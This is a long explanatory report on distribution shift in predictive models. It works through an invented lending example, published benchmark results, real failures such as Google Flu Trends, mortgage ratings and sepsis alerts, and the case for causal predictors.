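This time the method fails because it assumes that P(X|Y) is constant. Job cuts made missed bills more common among both defaulters (71.2%) and people who repaid (40.6%), but the method attributes the whole increase to more defaulters. The two old flagging rates are only 35.6 percentage points apart, so each one-point rise in the share of people who missed bills adds 2.8 points to the estimated default rate. With the new flagging rates, the same equation would give the correct 30.6%, but the lender can't know those rates until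 it sees who defaults.

The lender would see no sign of a problem in the calculation unless the estimated default rate exceeded 100%. That would happen only if the missed-bill rate passed 60.6%, which would require job cuts to reach 81% of borrowers.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, when the assumptions hold, the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow. The error bound loosens as the classifier gets worse at separating the outcomes. For a continuous outcome, such as the amount lost on a loan, the weight still depends only on the outcome, but *Learning under Target Shift* describes estimating this weight as comparatively underexplored.

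### Four causes of the same inputs

The types describe distributions, and quite different events can produce the same type. Until the new loans mature, the lender knows only that half of the new cases have a missed bill. Here are four ways that could have come about, starting from the same old file:

| What happened | Default with a missed bill | Default without | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker sends more applicants who missed a bill, choosing by that record alone | 28.7% | 8.0% | 18.3% |
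| A postal strike makes some people miss bills they would have paid | 22.6% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Job cuts spread from 20% to 60% of borrowers | 43.6% | 17.6% | 30.6% |
| The new cases come from an archive that kept every defaulted loan but only 7% of repaid ones | 85.2% | 55.4% | 70.3% |

Importance weighting gives the right answer in the broker case, and black-box shift estimation gives it in the archive case. The input data are identical in all four rows, so the lender can't use them to choose a method and has to know something about where the applicants came from.

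The broker produces a covariate shift even though job cuts still confound the relationship between missed bills and default. The broker selects people only by whether they missed a bill, so among those who did, the share facing job cuts stays at 46.7%. *TAFFY* (2026) uses the same principle to construct artificial covariate shifts, giving extra weight to rows of a table based only on their features.

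The postal strike affects default only through missed bills, but it is not a covariate shift, because it changes the risk of default among people who have missed a bill. (The figures assume that two in seven of those who would have paid on time miss a bill instead, and that this adds as much to their risk as any other missed bill.) People who missed a bill because of the post are less likely to face job cuts than those who missed one for the usual reasons, so a missed bill becomes weaker evidence of trouble at work. The graph U → X → Y guarantees covariate shift only if no other hidden cause connects X with Y, which is a strong assumption in lending.

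### Noise, outliers, selection and broken feeds

Records can also look different when no borrower's circumstances have changed, most simply because of sampling noise. Suppose 200 new borrowers with a missed bill reach the end of their loans. At the old default rate of 28.7%, the lender should expect 57 defaults, but about 95% of such batches would contain between 45 and 70, so 66 defaults (33%) would be unremarkable. The 87 defaults expected in the recession would be more than four standard deviations above the old average.

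An outlier is a single case unlike the rest, such as an applicant with forty missed bills. It may be a typing error or an unusual person. If the difference between old and new records disappears when the analyst removes one case, there is no evidence of a shift. It is easier to make the reverse mistake and assume that nothing has shifted because there are no outliers. After the recession, each applicant on file looks ordinary because the lender had seen every combination of recorded values before, so a program that searches for outliers would find none.

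Selection into the data is harder to separate from shift because it changes the joint distribution of the records, as the broker and the archive show, but it doesn't change anyone's risk. Suppose that, with no recession, the lender begins telephoning employers and turns away half of the applicants who face job cuts. Among the loans it makes, the default rate falls from 28.7% to 22.2% for borrowers with a missed bill and from 8.0% to 6.6% for those without. An analyst who saw only completed loans might think the economy had improved. The rejected applications, if the lender kept them, would show that it hadn't.

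A broken data pipeline can look like concept shift. If the feed from the utility company fails for a random half of applicants and the lender's software records each blank as "no missed bill", the recorded share of missed bills halves to 15%. The default rate among applicants recorded as having no missed bill rises from 8.0% to 11.6%, because that group now includes 1,500 people who did miss one. The lender should repair the feed, because retraining on these records would build the fault into the model. Comparing a sample of the lender's records with the utility's own would expose the problem. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) lists drift in labels or measurements among the contributors to concept shift that researchers have not yet separated.

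The correction is harder if the utility shortens its grace period from thirty days to ten. More people now have a missed bill on file, and the feed is reporting the utility's records accurately. Part of this is a change of definition, since someone who pays on day twenty was as good a risk last year, when they were recorded as paying on time. If the lender obtained payment dates, it could apply the old definition to new applicants. But late fees now start on day eleven and push some people into default, and converting the records would not correct for that. In this report's terms the whole event is a distribution shift, because the recording of data is part of the data-generating process, but the lender has to account for the new definition and the effect of the fees separately.

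### How often concept shift dominates

Liu, Wang and colleagues published the best-known measurement for tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They built a set of tests called WhyShift from five datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. Models trained on one state, city or year made predictions for another. For each comparison they ran 22 learning methods with 200 settings each, which came to more than 86,000 model configurations across all comparisons. They then divided each loss of accuracy into the part due to changes in P(X) and the part due to changes in P(Y|X).

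That division requires comparing outcomes for similar people. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* explains the method. It starts with a "shared" mix of inputs, concentrated on kinds of people common in both populations. The change in the model's error is then split into three steps: from the old mix to the shared mix with old outcomes, from old outcomes to new ones on the shared mix, and from the shared mix to the new mix with new outcomes. The middle step measures concept shift. In the lender's recession, it accounts for about 75% of the increase in squared error from 0.113 to 0.211.

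Liu and colleagues chose seven comparisons to illustrate the range:

| Trained on → used on | Outcome | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income of at least $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Changed address in the past year | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
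| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger → older Californians (artificial) | Income of at least $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues report that concept shift was the main cause of the loss in 80% of 169 pairs with accuracy losses above 8 points. Elsewhere they say that concept shift caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs, and they don't reconcile the two figures. It is also unclear whether all 169 pairs lost more than 8 points. Another passage gives 169 as the number of possible pairs, which matches the total number of states, cities and years listed for the six natural comparisons, and the New York pair in the table lost only 6.4 points. The broad finding probably holds despite these inconsistencies, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

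The New York row matters more for a lender because it is the only one that compares two dates, and covariate shift accounts for most of the loss there. Liu and colleagues found covariate shift prominent only in comparisons over time. Most of their evidence concerns moving a model from one place to another, so it doesn't show that concept shift usually dominates when a model is used in the same place over time. They also had no medical data.

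Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the concept shift, and one case supports this. The California model did worst in Puerto Rico on college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. They guessed that language might matter there and added a measure of English proficiency from the census, which reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same measure did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota. They present this as a vignette rather than a rigorous analysis, which is fair, since they chose the variable after seeing where the model failed.

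Later work has mostly reused the same sources. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used three census datasets to study 7,650 pairs of source and target states, and again attributed changes in P(Y|X) to missing variables. Two of the researchers had worked on WhyShift, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper's main finding was that retraining a small neural network on 32 labelled cases from the new state raised performance on the insurance task by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested two leading programs for tabular data on nine datasets and found both more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much harm each kind of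 shift does.

TableShift, a collection assembled by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 prediction tasks. In one, predicting the repayment of home-equity credit, accuracy fell by 22.6 points between groups with different outside risk scores. Across tasks and 19 methods, accuracy on the original population and the size of the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new population. This result is consistent with label shift but doesn't establish it, because P(X|Y) may have changed too. The recession, for example, more than doubled the default rate and changed both conditionals. Methods designed to withstand label shift didn't close the gap in TableShift, but they used no data from the new population, so their results don't test black-box shift estimation. Gardner and colleagues expect nearly all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of the three types.

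## Real cases in which an unrecorded factor changed

The lender example is invented, so the cause of its losses is known. When a real model fails, investigators have to work out the cause afterwards, often without the records they would need to be sure. A badly built model or faulty data can sometimes explain the failure as well as a change in an unrecorded factor can. The evidence in the five cases below ranges from a controlled experiment to a count of hospital alerts that doesn't show how many were correct.

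### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. The neural networks received only the images, with no record of which hospital had taken them or how ill the patients were. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

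The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results on images that the networks had not seen in training:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
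| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparing images across the two hospitals, where knowing the hospital is almost enough to guess the answer. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the picture helped, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

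Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
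| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals and the worse it did on patients in Indiana. The hospitals and the labelling rules were the same in every row, so they can't explain the pattern. Ordinary overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training cases that don't recur, can't explain it either, because it would also have lowered the scores on new patients from the same hospitals.

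The reason the original rates differed so much is less clear. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Part of the 34.2% therefore comes from how cases were defined, as with the utility's shorter grace period in the lender example.

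The Indiana results are also imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Neither network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, and the network trained on data from both scored highest of the three in Indiana. Pooling the data may well have helped, but it would have been a mistake to expect a score of 0.931 there.

A model trained for a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified which of the two departments every test image came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). If the hospital swapped the scanners, a network that relied on differences between them could become less accurate even if the patients stayed the same.

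### Asthma and unrecorded treatment

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the learning programs produced rules that people could read, and one rule stated that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population.

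Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Its 46 inputs include age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, but not the treatment patients received after admission. An example with invented rates shows why this omission matters. Suppose 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and 25% of the remaining asthmatic patients die. The death rate among all asthmatic patients is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%, which is below the dataset's average of 10.86%. If a hospital sent them all home because of this figure, their death rate would rise to 25%.

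In this case, using the model would itself have changed the hidden factor. The model would have been correct when the hospital installed it and wrong as soon as doctors followed its advice. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they normally get, whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without that care.

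The project's researchers noticed the danger in time. Their neural networks were their most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. They still chose logistic regression, because although it also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, that error was a single negative weight that anyone could find and change. The neural networks had presumably learned the same error, and might have learned similar ones about other patients that nobody would spot. Two decades later, the more readable model built by Caruana and colleagues also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Its AUC was still 0.857 on held-out patients, who had received the same kind of care.

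Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model might not be enough, because the model could attribute part of asthma's effect to wheezing, which is also an input.

Nobody knows how large the error would have been, because the 46 inputs don't show how much of the asthmatic patients' advantage came from intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, also attributes part of the advantage to people with asthma often seeking help sooner. That part might have survived a change in hospital policy. Measuring the two effects separately would require withholding care from some asthmatic patients, which would be unethical.

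### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also publishes this figure, but typically about two weeks late. To build the model, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept 45 terms. The model used the relative frequencies of these searches as inputs. It had no data on how readily people search when they have flu, or on what the search engine prompts them to search for next, and it treated both as constant.

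In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends' estimates were more than double the CDC's figures. The estimates had also been more than 50% too high in the previous season, and they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. Their mean absolute error on new data was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from old CDC figures and 0.232 for a combination of Google's estimates and the old CDC figures.

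The search engine had changed in the meantime. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest more search terms, and in February 2012 that it had begun to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up flu might now follow a suggestion and also look up flu treatments. If each sick person makes twice as many flu searches, a model that treats searches as proportional to flu will estimate twice as much flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. The evidence is indirect, though. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders had to look for similar ones with a public tool that gave only national figures, while the model used regional ones.

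Press coverage doesn't account for two years of overestimates, though most people blamed it at the time. It may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13 by leading worried but healthy people to search for flu.

The first version of Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and overfitting explains that failure at least as well as a changed hidden cause does. With 50 million search terms to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms were bound to fit for reasons unrelated to flu. Pure chance was a minor danger, because even the best match among 50 million random series would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with 1,152 independent points. Terms that follow the seasons were much more dangerous, and the engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball. Winter is a common cause of flu and of basketball searches, so a model built on such terms works until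 flu arrives out of season, as it did in 2009. In this case, the overfitting and hidden-cause explanations describe the same mistake.

The engineers then revised the model, and the revised version produced the later overestimates. Some of its terms may still have been poor choices, but poorly chosen terms would more naturally produce errors in both directions, and nearly all of these errors were overestimates.

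The search engine affects what people type but not who gets flu, so strictly speaking it isn't a hidden cause of the outcome. Flu leads to searches, and the mechanism linking the two changed, so P(X|Y) changed. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out in *Twitter*, a short reply to other researchers, that not every project of this kind has the same problems. But many companies rewrite the software that generates their data, and they have little reason to consider who else uses the data.

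### Mortgage ratings and national house prices

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's used models of mortgage pools to rate securities made from American home loans. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, most mortgages in the riskier categories ended up in such securities, and most of those securities were rated investment grade. Each security was divided into slices, with holders of the top slice paid first from borrowers' payments and holders of the bottom slice taking the first losses. Banks then pooled the riskier slices of many securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they sliced in the same way. According to the Commission's final report (FCIC), the banks were trying to gain from diversification.

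Diversification protects investors only to the extent that loans fail for separate reasons. In an invented pool of 100 mortgages, the top slice loses money if more than 20 borrowers default. Each borrower has a 7% chance of defaulting if house prices rise and a 37% chance if they fall.

| What the analyst assumes | Average default rate | Chance that the top slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| House prices always rise | 7% | 1 in 200,000 |
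| The right average rate, but loans fail independently | 10% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Prices fall across the country one time in ten | 10% | 1 in 10 |

In the second row, the analyst has the correct probability for every borrower but is still wrong about the security by a factor of more than 100. Neither a larger pool nor a CDO made from many such pools would help, because a national fall in prices would affect them all at once.

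The agencies were in the position of the analyst in the first row, or at best the second. They had little data on how high-risk mortgages performed, lacked data from a period of flat or falling house prices, and made wrong assumptions about how much losses would coincide. House prices were known, but they were missing from the models in the sense that the old loans couldn't show what a national fall would do. For the lender, the nearest equivalent is the closure of employers, a hidden state absent from the training data.

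The losses were very large. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reports that among subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) made from 2005 to 2007, 53% of those with adjustable interest rates and 48% of those with fixed rates fell at least 90 days behind on payments at some point.

A popular explanation blames the terms of the loans, which often had a low interest rate for two years and then a higher one. Foote and colleagues show that this doesn't fit the data:

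| Loans made in | Interest rate for the first two years | What happened to the rate after two years | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7.5% | Rose to 11.4% | Lowest of the three, with no jump when the rate rose |
| January 2006 | 8.5% | Rose to 9.9% | Higher |
| January 2007 | | Did not rise | Highest |

The loans with the largest increase in payments did best. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when the loan began. Repayment depended much more on when borrowers took out their loans than on changes in their payments, as one would expect if something outside the loan files affected everyone at once.

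Foote and colleagues agree that house prices were central but dispute that information was missing. They argue that buyers of mortgage securities had plenty of data and measured the risks accurately but believed that house prices would keep rising. If so, adding house prices to the models would not have prevented the losses, because the users would have entered an optimistic forecast. The Senate inquiry's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that competition for business influenced the ratings and that the rating agencies knew of growing mortgage fraud and lax lending but failed to factor them in. By 2006 the agencies also knew that their ratings were inaccurate and had revised their models, but they didn't apply the new models to existing securities, which delayed thousands of downgrades.

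Bad data and bad incentives therefore explain much of why the ratings were too generous, but they explain less well why so many securities failed together. Foote and colleagues note that the top-rated slices of CDOs did much worse than the top-rated slices of ordinary mortgage securities, although subprime loans backed both. A common cause would produce that difference, because a CDO concentrates slices that fail in the same circumstances.

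### Sepsis alerts during Covid-19

Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused these alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Covid-19, a disease that didn't exist when Epic built the model, had reached the hospital three to four weeks earlier.

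Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the situation three weeks before each hospital's first case of Covid-19 with the situation three weeks after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

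Two hidden factors had changed. Many patients now had a new disease, and hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. The cancellations can't account for the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equaled only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how the model responded to them.

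Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and the extra alerts don't show that it had fallen. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined 431,017 stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Among patients who tested positive for the virus, 28.2% had sepsis associated with it, while presumed bacterial sepsis occurred in 7.1% of all stays. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. They may still have been unhelpful because many hospitals designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, as Wong and colleagues note.

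A model can raise more alerts while a smaller proportion of them are false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a sepsis model that flags 62% of patients with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. Sepsis occurs in 3.3% of the hospital stays, so about 85% of alerts are false. If the share of patients with sepsis doubled and the two flagging rates stayed the same, the model would flag 15.7% of patients instead of 14.0%, but only 74% of alerts would be false.

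The Epic model may also have been unreliable before the pandemic. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, cites a validation study in which the model performed poorly on hospital patients. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* states that a widely used sepsis system had to be switched off during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt to changing patient demographics, but the alert counts don't establish this.

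Other studies have measured a loss of accuracy, but the measurement alone doesn't show what caused it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, it missed about one extra case and raised about seven extra false alarms per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis. Much can change in an intensive-care unit in that time, including the patients, their treatment and the way staff keep records.

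A more recent example is a model for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found an AUC of 0.76 on the model's original dataset, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second one from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. The virus and its treatment changed during 2021, and either change may have caused the drop. A lucky division of the first dataset into training and test cases could also have made the 0.76 too high, so the researchers redrew the training set 200 times to check.

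### How the cases compare

| Case | Unrecorded factor | How it changed or differed | Evidence that it caused the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Hospital and its mix of patients | Differed between hospitals | An experiment that varied only the pneumonia rates |
| Asthma | Intensity of treatment | Would have changed once doctors used the model | Known hospital practice, but no measured error |
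| Flu Trends | The search engine's influence on searches | Changed as Google altered its service | Timing, and searches that rose and fell with the errors |
| Mortgages | Effect of a national fall in house prices | Absent from the loan data | Losses that depended on the date of the loan, with several rival explanations |
| Sepsis alerts | Covid-19 and cancelled operations | Both changed within weeks | A rise in alerts, but no measure of accuracy |

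In all five cases, no one could have isolated the factor's effect using the original data, because the factor either hardly varied, as with house prices, or varied together with a recorded input, as intensive care did with asthma.

Better records would have helped in some of these cases but not in others. The pneumonia project could have recorded treatment, and Google knew when it changed its search engine. Recording which hospital each X-ray came from would help a model at the hospitals it was trained on, but not at a new one. Records from before 2020 could not have shown how Covid-19 would affect a sepsis model.

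The cases also differ in who causes the change. The rating agencies and the hospitals had no control over a housing slump or a pandemic. Google, by contrast, altered the searches its own model depended on, and doctors who followed the pneumonia model would have withdrawn the care that made its predictions accurate.

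## The argument for predicting from causes, and its tests on real data

An input that merely accompanies an outcome may stop accompanying it, so one proposed remedy is to leave such inputs out. A causal predictor uses only inputs that the analyst believes to be causes of the outcome. The idea has supporters in medicine. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a proposal by Piccininni (2020) to choose the predictors of an illness only from its causes and never from its consequences. The argument has four premises:

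1. Mechanisms change separately, so a change elsewhere leaves the outcome's mechanism alone.
2. The outcome's own mechanism has not changed.
3. The inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome.
4. The shift is large enough that relying on other inputs costs more than it gains.

The first three premises are enough to prove the conclusion that the causal predictor has the best worst-case performance. The fourth determines whether the predictor also does best in the particular environment where someone wants to use it.

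### What the guarantee promises

Suppose the lender buys a batch of finished loans from a rival whose file no longer shows who defaulted. It wants to estimate this from two inputs. One is heavy debt, which for this example is the only cause of default. The other is whether the borrower later rang a debt-advice line, which is a consequence of default. As in the lender's first file, 30% of borrowers have heavy debt, and the default rates are 20% and 5%. Of those who default, 60% ring the advice line, and so do 10% of those who repay. The probabilities of default are then:

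| | Rang | Did not ring | Debt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Light debt | 24% | 2.3% | 5% |

Using both inputs lowers the mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.066. Suppose the advice line then runs an advertising campaign, after which 40% of the borrowers who repay also ring it. On loans from this period, the two-input model's error rises to 0.102, while the debt-only model's error stays at 0.081.

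Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general result as

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where θ stands for the model's coefficients, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and 𝒬 contains every distribution that results from forcing the inputs to fixed values. For each model we find the member of 𝒬 that gives the largest average penalty (the "sup"), then choose the model for which this is smallest. Under the first three premises, the causal predictor is that model.

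The lender's example shows why. Suppose a new law requires every borrower to call the advice line. A call then carries no information, so no model can beat the debt-only rates. For borrowers with heavy debt, the debt-only model has an error of 0.16, while the two-input model, which still treats each call as a sign of default, has an error of 0.32. The debt-only model does worst when everyone has heavy debt, and its error is then 0.16 regardless of who calls. Any other model has an error of at least 0.16 if everyone has heavy debt and everyone must call.

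The guarantee limits the error but doesn't ensure the lowest error next year. It also doesn't cover values of the causes that never occurred in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that a predictor fitted to the causes in one environment remains optimal in another if P(Y | causes) stays the same, but only for values of the causes that the first environment contained. If all the old borrowers had light debt, the lender could choose the right input and still not know what to predict for borrowers with heavy debt.

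### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The first premise comes from economics. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it would still hold when other parts of the system changed. In his example, a driver could measure precisely how a car's speed on a flat, dry road depends on the throttle. That relation would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it could fail as soon as any part of the engine changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics that govern the parts would still hold.

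Robert Lucas applied the idea to economic policy in 1976. Economists had estimated how inflation and unemployment moved together, and some advised governments to accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. But the relation depended on how much inflation people expected. A government that deliberately raised inflation would change those expectations, and so change the relation it was relying on.

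Lucas's critique is a good reason to distrust correlations, but it also counts against the first premise. People respond to changes elsewhere, so one decision can alter several mechanisms at once. If the lender announced a generous hardship scheme, some people might borrow more, and some borrowers might try less hard to repay. That one rule change would then have altered the mechanisms for both debt and default.

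### Searching for stable relations

Analysts rarely know the causal graph, so several methods search for relations that stay the same across two or more training environments, because these stable relations may be causal. Machine-learning papers usually call the environments domains.

Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. The method tests, for every possible set of inputs, whether the outcome's distribution given those inputs is the same in all environments. It reports only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. Suppose the lender has loans from before and after the advertising campaign, and the share of borrowers with heavy debt also rose from 30% to 60%.

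| Borrowers compared | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5% | 14% |
| Those who rang | 38.6% | 19.6% |
| Those with heavy debt | 20% | 20% |
| Those with heavy debt who rang | 60% | 27.3% |

Only the set containing debt alone passes, so the method reports debt as a cause. If the share with heavy debt had stayed at 30%, the overall default rate would also have been stable, so the empty set would have passed and the method would have reported nothing. Reporting nothing in such cases keeps false discoveries rare when the assumptions hold, but it often leaves the analyst with no answer. In the recession that spread job cuts, every set of recorded inputs would have failed, because the default rate changed overall and within both groups.

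Testing every subset of inputs soon becomes impractical, since thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this search. It trains a model with two parts, φ, which turns the inputs into features, and f, which makes a forecast from those features. Training minimises the total error over the environments while requiring that the same f be the best possible choice in each environment separately. If φ included the calls, the best f would differ between the two periods, because heavy debt plus a call meant a 60% risk before the campaign and 27.3% after it. The requirement therefore favours a φ that leaves out the calls.

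Risk extrapolation (REx) instead adds a penalty when the error varies between environments, which is a rougher criterion. It would penalise the debt-only model even though the model's probabilities are right both before and after heavy debt spreads to 60% of borrowers. The model's error still rises from 0.081 to 0.115, because default is harder to predict for people with heavy debt.

These methods and their relatives assume different kinds of stability. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, observe that the methods generally contradict each other and that none consistently improves performance on real shifts. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no algorithm with a single fixed independence condition can produce the best classifier on every dataset,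 and proposes deriving the condition from the causal graph. Salaudeen and Koyejo, in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, similarly divide causal graphs into those where ordinary fitting already finds stable features and those where it doesn't. Both approaches require the analyst to know something about the graph, although the search for stable relations was meant to supply that knowledge.

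### Changed mechanisms, missing causes and mild shifts

The second premise fails whenever the mechanism that produces the outcome differs between environments, as it did when the lender stopped rescheduling loans. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect this. Smaller classes may improve results in Tennessee but do much less in California, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that causal regularities often hold in fewer settings than people suppose. California hired many inexperienced teachers to staff its extra classrooms, which may explain part of the difference. If so, one could also describe the mechanism as the same in both states, with teachers' experience as a missing cause.

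The third premise already failed in the lender's case. The model's only input, a missed bill, is a cause of default, so the model was a causal predictor, yet its forecasts still went wrong in the recession. No lender can list every cause of default, let alone record them all.

If the third premise did hold, causal predictors would have little advantage over models that use every input when a bank decides on a loan. Once all the direct causes are known, another input can add information only if it is a consequence of the outcome or shares a consequence with it. When someone applies for a loan, the default hasn't happened yet, so it has no consequences to record. The non-causes would therefore add nothing, and with enough data a model using every input would give the same forecasts as the causal predictor. If that model forecasts better, the list of causes must be incomplete.

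In the advice-line example, whether the fourth premise holds depends on the size of the shift. A milder campaign would make the two-input model's probabilities slightly wrong, but they would still be more accurate than those based on debt alone unless the share of repaying borrowers who ring rose from 10% to more than about 23%. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that causal inputs gave the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift.

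### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the claim on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. In each task, they trained models on data from some environments, such as certain states or racial groups, and measured accuracy in others.

They used published research and expert advice to sort the inputs. An input counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A larger group, called "arguably causal", also included inputs that might affect the outcome, even if the outcome might affect them too. They labelled clear consequences of the outcome anti-causal. For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people change their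 habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. The anti-causal inputs included high blood pressure and heart disease.

| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
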